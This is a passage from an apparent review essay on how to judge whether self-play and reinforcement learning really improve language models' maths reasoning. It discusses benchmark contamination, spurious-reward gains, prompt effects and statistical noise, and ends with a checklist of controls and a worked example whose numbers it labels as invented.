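### Lucky guesses and checked proofs

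Large values of k also cause difficulty on problems with short answers, because they give a model more chances to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 independent guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Models can often guess better than that, since a problem may make small or round numbers more likely.

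The starting model probably benefits more from lucky guesses. In Yang's controlled experiment, the starting model gave an average of 18 different answers to each problem, compared with about four after GRPO training. A model that spreads its guesses more widely will hit the right answer more often over hundreds of attempts, even if its reasoning is no better. Some of the apparent loss at large k may therefore come from having fewer lucky guesses.

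Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for AIME 2024 problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. Of the six problems they could judge, the starting model had at least one valid solution to five, and the trained model to four. So most of the successes were genuine, but guessing is common enough to matter when a crossing depends on a few problems. Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter version of pass@k that also requires correct reasoning, and RLVR looks better by that measure.

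Lucky guesses are less of a problem in code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by chance. Formal proofs avoid the problem almost completely, because Lean checks the whole argument and not just the conclusion. The theorems proved by Self-Guided Self-Play are therefore not lucky guesses, but only an equally long search with the starting model could show which of them needed training.

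### Self-play from random weights

All the experiments so far began with a pretrained model, so it is unclear how much of the result depended on what the model had already learned. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started instead with two small, randomly initialised networks. Neither network trained on text, images or other natural data, so the result can't come from recalling such data.

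One network, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation. Running a program produces a sequence of bytes, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. The other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it. The generator trains by reinforcement learning to write programs that are useful to the learner.

The learner trains on complete sequences by next-token prediction, as in ordinary pretraining. Unlike a model trained with RLVR, it makes no attempts at a problem and receives no reward or verdict. Every byte provides a correct target, so it can learn from a sequence it would almost never have produced itself. The first premise of the support argument therefore does not apply to the learner.

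Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But a program can make any sequence harder to predict by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. The researchers instead compared the gradient for each new sequence with the direction in which the learner's parameters had moved over the most recent half of training, and gave a high reward when the sequence would cause a large change along that direction. *CompassPlay* also uses gradients, but it compares them with gradients from real problems, whereas this method needs only the learner's own history.

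The learner became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech, melodies and DNA as computation increased. It improved much more slowly when trained on programs drawn at random from the same language, so the improvement depended on the generator learning what to write. The generator produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. Training on data from artificial grammars gave better results than self-play on text and code, but worse results on images, music and speech.

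The learner could also pick up tasks from examples in its input, without further training. Given enough examples, it reversed strings and recalled stored pairs with almost perfect accuracy, and it began to add numbers. The generator also kept improving. When Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on programs collected up to different points in the run, those that received later programs predicted natural data better. The amount of learnable structure in the programs, measured by epiplexity, grew steadily, whereas it fluctuated in the runs of Absolute Zero's tasks.

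This is clear evidence that self-generated data can teach skills that the networks lacked at the start and that transfer to unfamiliar data. The experiment was not entirely separate from natural data, because the researchers used prediction scores on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The networks also had fewer than 25 million parameters, and most of the tests measured prediction rather than problem-solving. A large pretrained model has probably already learned many of these general patterns from natural data, and the researchers did not test whether self-play could add to them.

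## Recalled answers, meaningless rewards and noisy scores

Even if a model trains without any human-written problems after pretraining, its pretraining text may include the test problems, because people post benchmark problems and their solutions online. MATH-500, a common test in self-play papers, takes its problems from a collection published in 2021. The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, so their pretraining text could have included the solutions.

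### Completing a problem from its first words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorised problems by showing models only the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each one. They counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B was shown only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which give no hint of the number 2²⁴. It still completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

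The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing 60% of it.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

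Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in maths, also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing 60% of the text, and to 41.2% after seeing 40%. Llama got 2.4% right after seeing 60%. The AIME contest provides especially convincing evidence of recall, because both Qwen models reproduced several problems from 2024 but none from the 2025 contest, which took place after their release.

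A model can complete a problem correctly without remembering it, by guessing a few missing words. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which are newer than the model. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) measured this effect with 60% of the text given. On MATH-500, the test flagged 13.5% of the problems with at most eight words left as memorised by Qwen3-1.7B, and none of those with at least 25 words left.

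The test can also miss contamination if the model was trained on reworded problems. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) created such a case by rewording GSM8K problems while keeping their numbers and answers. A model trained on these could have memorised the answers without being able to reproduce the original text.

Other model families can't be assumed to be free of contamination either. On the contamination measure in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% and Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 70.8% for the MATH benchmark, compared with 45.9% for Qwen3-4B. The baseline, the older model Pythia-1.4B, scored about 15%.

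These findings make many self-play gains harder to interpret. AIME 2025 was the only one of Absolute Zero's maths tests written after Qwen2.5 came out, and the 7-billion-parameter coder model solved just two more AIME 2025 problems after training than before.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a gain on such benchmarks can mean little. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on existing maths problems, but replaced the usual reward with weaker or useless ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table gives its gains in percentage points.

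| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | it is correct | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 | – |
| Wrong answers | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | it contains something in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

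For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues selected the problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong and rewarded only those wrong answers. The model's score still rose substantially, which is another reason not to treat a higher score as evidence that the pseudo-labels in a voting loop were right.

On AIME 2025, rewarding true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The useless rewards also mostly failed on other model families. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with true answers, and the Llama models often did not improve or got worse.

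Contamination could explain these results, but Shao and colleagues proposed another explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. Making the original model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points. But code can't be the whole explanation, because training on wrong answers helped just as much on MATH-500 when the reward excluded code.

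Random rewards push every answer up and down equally often, so it is surprising that they have any consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far GRPO moves each token's probability in one round of updates. A typical limit is 1.2 times the old probability. Once a token passes its limit, further rewards have no effect, but penalties still lower its probability. A token at 50% reaches its limit at 60%, while a token at 85% has a limit of 102%, which it can never reach. On average, the outputs the model already produces most often therefore become more likely, whether they are memorised answers or habits such as writing code.

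Wu and colleagues tried to separate memory from mathematical ability by using problems the model could not have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Since the answers are often long decimals, the reward gave credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − ½ × min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

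Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* the correct one. An answer of 200.5 when the correct value is 200 earns about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained on 700 expressions and held out 300. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, which faded on ten-step ones, and rewarding inaccurate answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. This goes somewhat too far, because novelty is not the only difference between long decimal arithmetic and competition problems. The arithmetic may also involve fewer useful habits that training with random rewards could strengthen.

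### An internal route to stored answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with useless rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. During training on wrong answers, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text, including the problem, rose. The model got better at predicting these particular answers but worse at predicting text in general. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

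The researchers then tried to locate the change in the stack of layers through which the model processes text. They suspected that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall, so they put the original weights back into parts of those layers and tested the model on problems they had labelled as leaked. Accuracy on these MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78%, so restoring the weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. Restoring them had no effect on LiveMathBench, which is newer.

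The evidence is weaker than it looks. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but better formatting or a switch to Python could cause the same change. Wu and colleagues found almost no memorised text from Minerva, one of the two benchmarks that Yan and colleagues called contaminated. The original model also scored 78% on problems chosen because it had got them wrong, which suggests that the selection depended partly on chance or on how Yan and colleagues tested the model.

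A more careful experiment weakened the suspected route only when a detector found signs of recall. The intervention acted on 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly learned to answer, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It never acted on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that some of the new correct answers relied on recall. The other 109 stayed correct, so they may have come from memories stored elsewhere or from something other than memory.

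### Random rewards on new problems

Later work disputes both main explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on random rewards. In these runs, the score often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared several training algorithms and found that GRPO with random rewards raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another. The score stayed flat with two algorithms that don't use clipping or similar shortcuts, as theory predicts.

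Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. In one run, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. This shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because there were signs that MATH-500 was in the training data of both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1. *Mirage or Method?* also links the effect to how well the starting model can already do the task.

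The strongest evidence that contamination isn't the full explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining and trained each on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of the main pretraining stage, rewards based on true answers raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points, from 13.5%. The model can't have memorised these problems, so random rewards must have brought out some ability it wasn't using.

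The effect varied widely between runs and between versions. Four of the eight runs from that version ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across 12 versions from the later stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction telling the model to solve a maths problem and put its answer in a set format, the best run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The random tokens contained no mathematics to learn, so the model probably learned to respond to the instruction more consistently.

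A random-reward run can therefore show that a gain doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers, but not whether the gain comes from memory or from unused ability. *Olmo 3* (2025) used such a run to test for contamination and took the lack of improvement as a sign that the data cleaning had worked. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model may fail to improve with random rewards for other reasons. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question.

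### Prompts and answer formats

Part of the apparent gain can come from testing the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than official or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly tested starting model. Better prompts, suitable sampling settings and more careful answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

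Base models are especially sensitive to the prompt because they have not learned to follow a chat format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the scores of its base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 gain from RLVR only brought it back to the score it had reached without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards did.

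The required answer format matters too. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reports that reasoning was more stable during reinforcement learning when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, a format the base model had learned in pretraining, than when it asked for a line beginning with "Answer:".

A self-play paper should therefore report the starting model's score with the best of several ordinary prompts, using separate problems to choose the prompt. It should also include a training run that rewards only the answer format, as the Self-Questioning experiments did.

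### Thirty problems are very few

If a model solves a share p of n problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that solves six of the 30 problems on an AIME scores 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30), or 7.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%. If the model solves nine problems after training, its score rises by 10 points, but the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, assuming the two results are independent, so the gain could easily be chance.

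More attempts per problem remove only part of the error. Suppose the model solves 12 of the 30 problems half the time and never solves the other 18, so its average is again 20%. With one attempt per problem, random variation in the model's answers gives that average a standard error of 5.8 points. With 32 attempts, this falls to 1.0. But the 30 problems are a small sample of possible contest problems, which contributes a separate standard error of 4.5 points however many attempts the model makes. Comparing two models on the same problems cancels some of that error, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

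Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the noise in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to eight points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of this size.

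They also retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning. The reported gains on AIME 2024 were all within the chance variation in the starting model's scores.

Large benchmarks are less noisy. At a score of 50%, MATH-500 has a standard error of 2.2 points. But its problems are old and widely copied, so models may have seen them in training. A new AIME avoids this risk, but it has so few problems that its scores are noisy. Researchers can reduce both problems by pooling several recent contests or by writing altered versions of older problems.

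### Checks for a self-play result

No single test separates all these explanations, but the following checks together cover most of them.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Test on problems dated after the model's data cutoff | Recall of the test problems |
| Change the numbers in older problems | Recall of the final answers |
| Change the structure of older problems | Recall of a fixed method |
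| Repeat the training on a second model family | A quirk of one family's pretraining |
| Test the starting model with its best prompt | A starting score that is too low |
| Train with a reward for format only | Gains from learning how to present answers |
| Train with random rewards | Gains that don't depend on correct answers |
| Train on human-written problems with equal compute | Gains that ordinary RLVR would also bring |
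| Keep the proposer frozen | Gains from a supply of new problems, without learning to write better ones |
| Repeat each run with several seeds | Luck in training and sampling |
| Search the generated problems for near-copies of test items | Practice on the test itself |

Testing on problems newer than the model is the simplest protection against recall. *Seirênes* (2026), a self-play method that adds distractions to problems, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026, a contest held more than a year after the model's release. Recall is very unlikely to explain that gain, though better formatting still could. This protection is incomplete, because contest writers sometimes reuse ideas. According to *How Much Is Left Matters*, the organisation MathArena found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems had been online before the contest.

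Altered problems can show what a model has memorised. The memorised question about 2²⁴ has the answer 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Changing the number to 2³⁶ makes the answer 8, so a model that recalls "7" fails, but one that remembers the method of counting divisors still succeeds. Asking about 2²⁴ × 3³⁶ changes the structure of the problem, because n must now divide both 24 and 36, and the answer is 5.

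Changing only the numbers may be too easy a test for contamination. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave correct answers when they substituted new numbers into benchmark problems, but it stopped using code when they retold the problem as a different story. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* changed GSM8K more thoroughly by redefining its arithmetic operators, and the signs of contamination disappeared.

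The search for near-copies matters more in self-play than in ordinary RLVR, because a proposer that has memorised a test problem may write it out as a new one. Researchers could catch even copies with a different story by comparing solution programs, as R-Diverse does. They should then remove the matching problems from the test and recalculate the score.

Prompts also need checking. In *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), a rival self-play method's apparent advantage on the logic benchmark ZebraLogic came from a leak in a prompt written for one of the model's roles. None of the paper's self-play and reinforcement-learning methods consistently beat the base model on nine benchmarks further from the training tasks.

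The comparison at equal compute has to include the compute used to write and filter the problems and to run all the solver attempts that score the proposer. A self-play run may use several times as much compute per training problem as a run on human-written problems. If both runs stop after the same number of updates, the one on human-written problems has received less compute.

### A ten-point gain, taken apart

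Suppose a self-play method raises a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 40 to 50 on an average of older maths benchmarks. The researchers run the controls with five seeds each and get these invented results:

| Run | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, default prompt | 40 |
| Starting model, best prompt | 43 |
| Format-only reward | 45 |
| Random reward | 46 |
| Human-written problems, equal compute | 49 |
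| Self-play with a frozen proposer | 49 |
| Full self-play | 50 |

A better prompt gives three of the ten points without any training. Rewarding only the format brings the score to 45, and random rewards bring it to 46. The last four points depend on rewarding correct answers. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.9. The four-point lead over random rewards is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the one-point lead over human-written problems could be, and so could the lead over the frozen proposer.

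Some of the four-point gain could still come from recall, because correct rewards can also strengthen memorised answers. The researchers collect 300 problems published after the model's data cutoff and let each model attempt every problem 32 times. Full self-play scores 24% and the random-reward control 21%. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across problems, the choice of problems adds a standard error of 1.2 points, or about 1.5 when combined with the variation between seeds. The three-point gain is then twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of better problem-solving. With only 30 new problems, the standard error would be about 3.8 points, too large to distinguish the same gain from noise.

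On altered versions of the older problems, self-play scores four points higher than the random-reward run when only the numbers change and two points higher when the structure changes. Some of the improvement therefore seems tied to familiar methods. A Llama model trained in the same way gains two points over its own random-reward control, so the effect probably isn't confined to Qwen. Removing a few test problems that resemble generated ones changes the results by less than half a point.

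The researchers could then claim that self-play improved the model by about three points on new maths problems, rather than ten. They would have no good evidence that self-written problems work better than human-written ones, or that training the proposer helped. But matching human-written problems would still be valuable in a field that has few of them.
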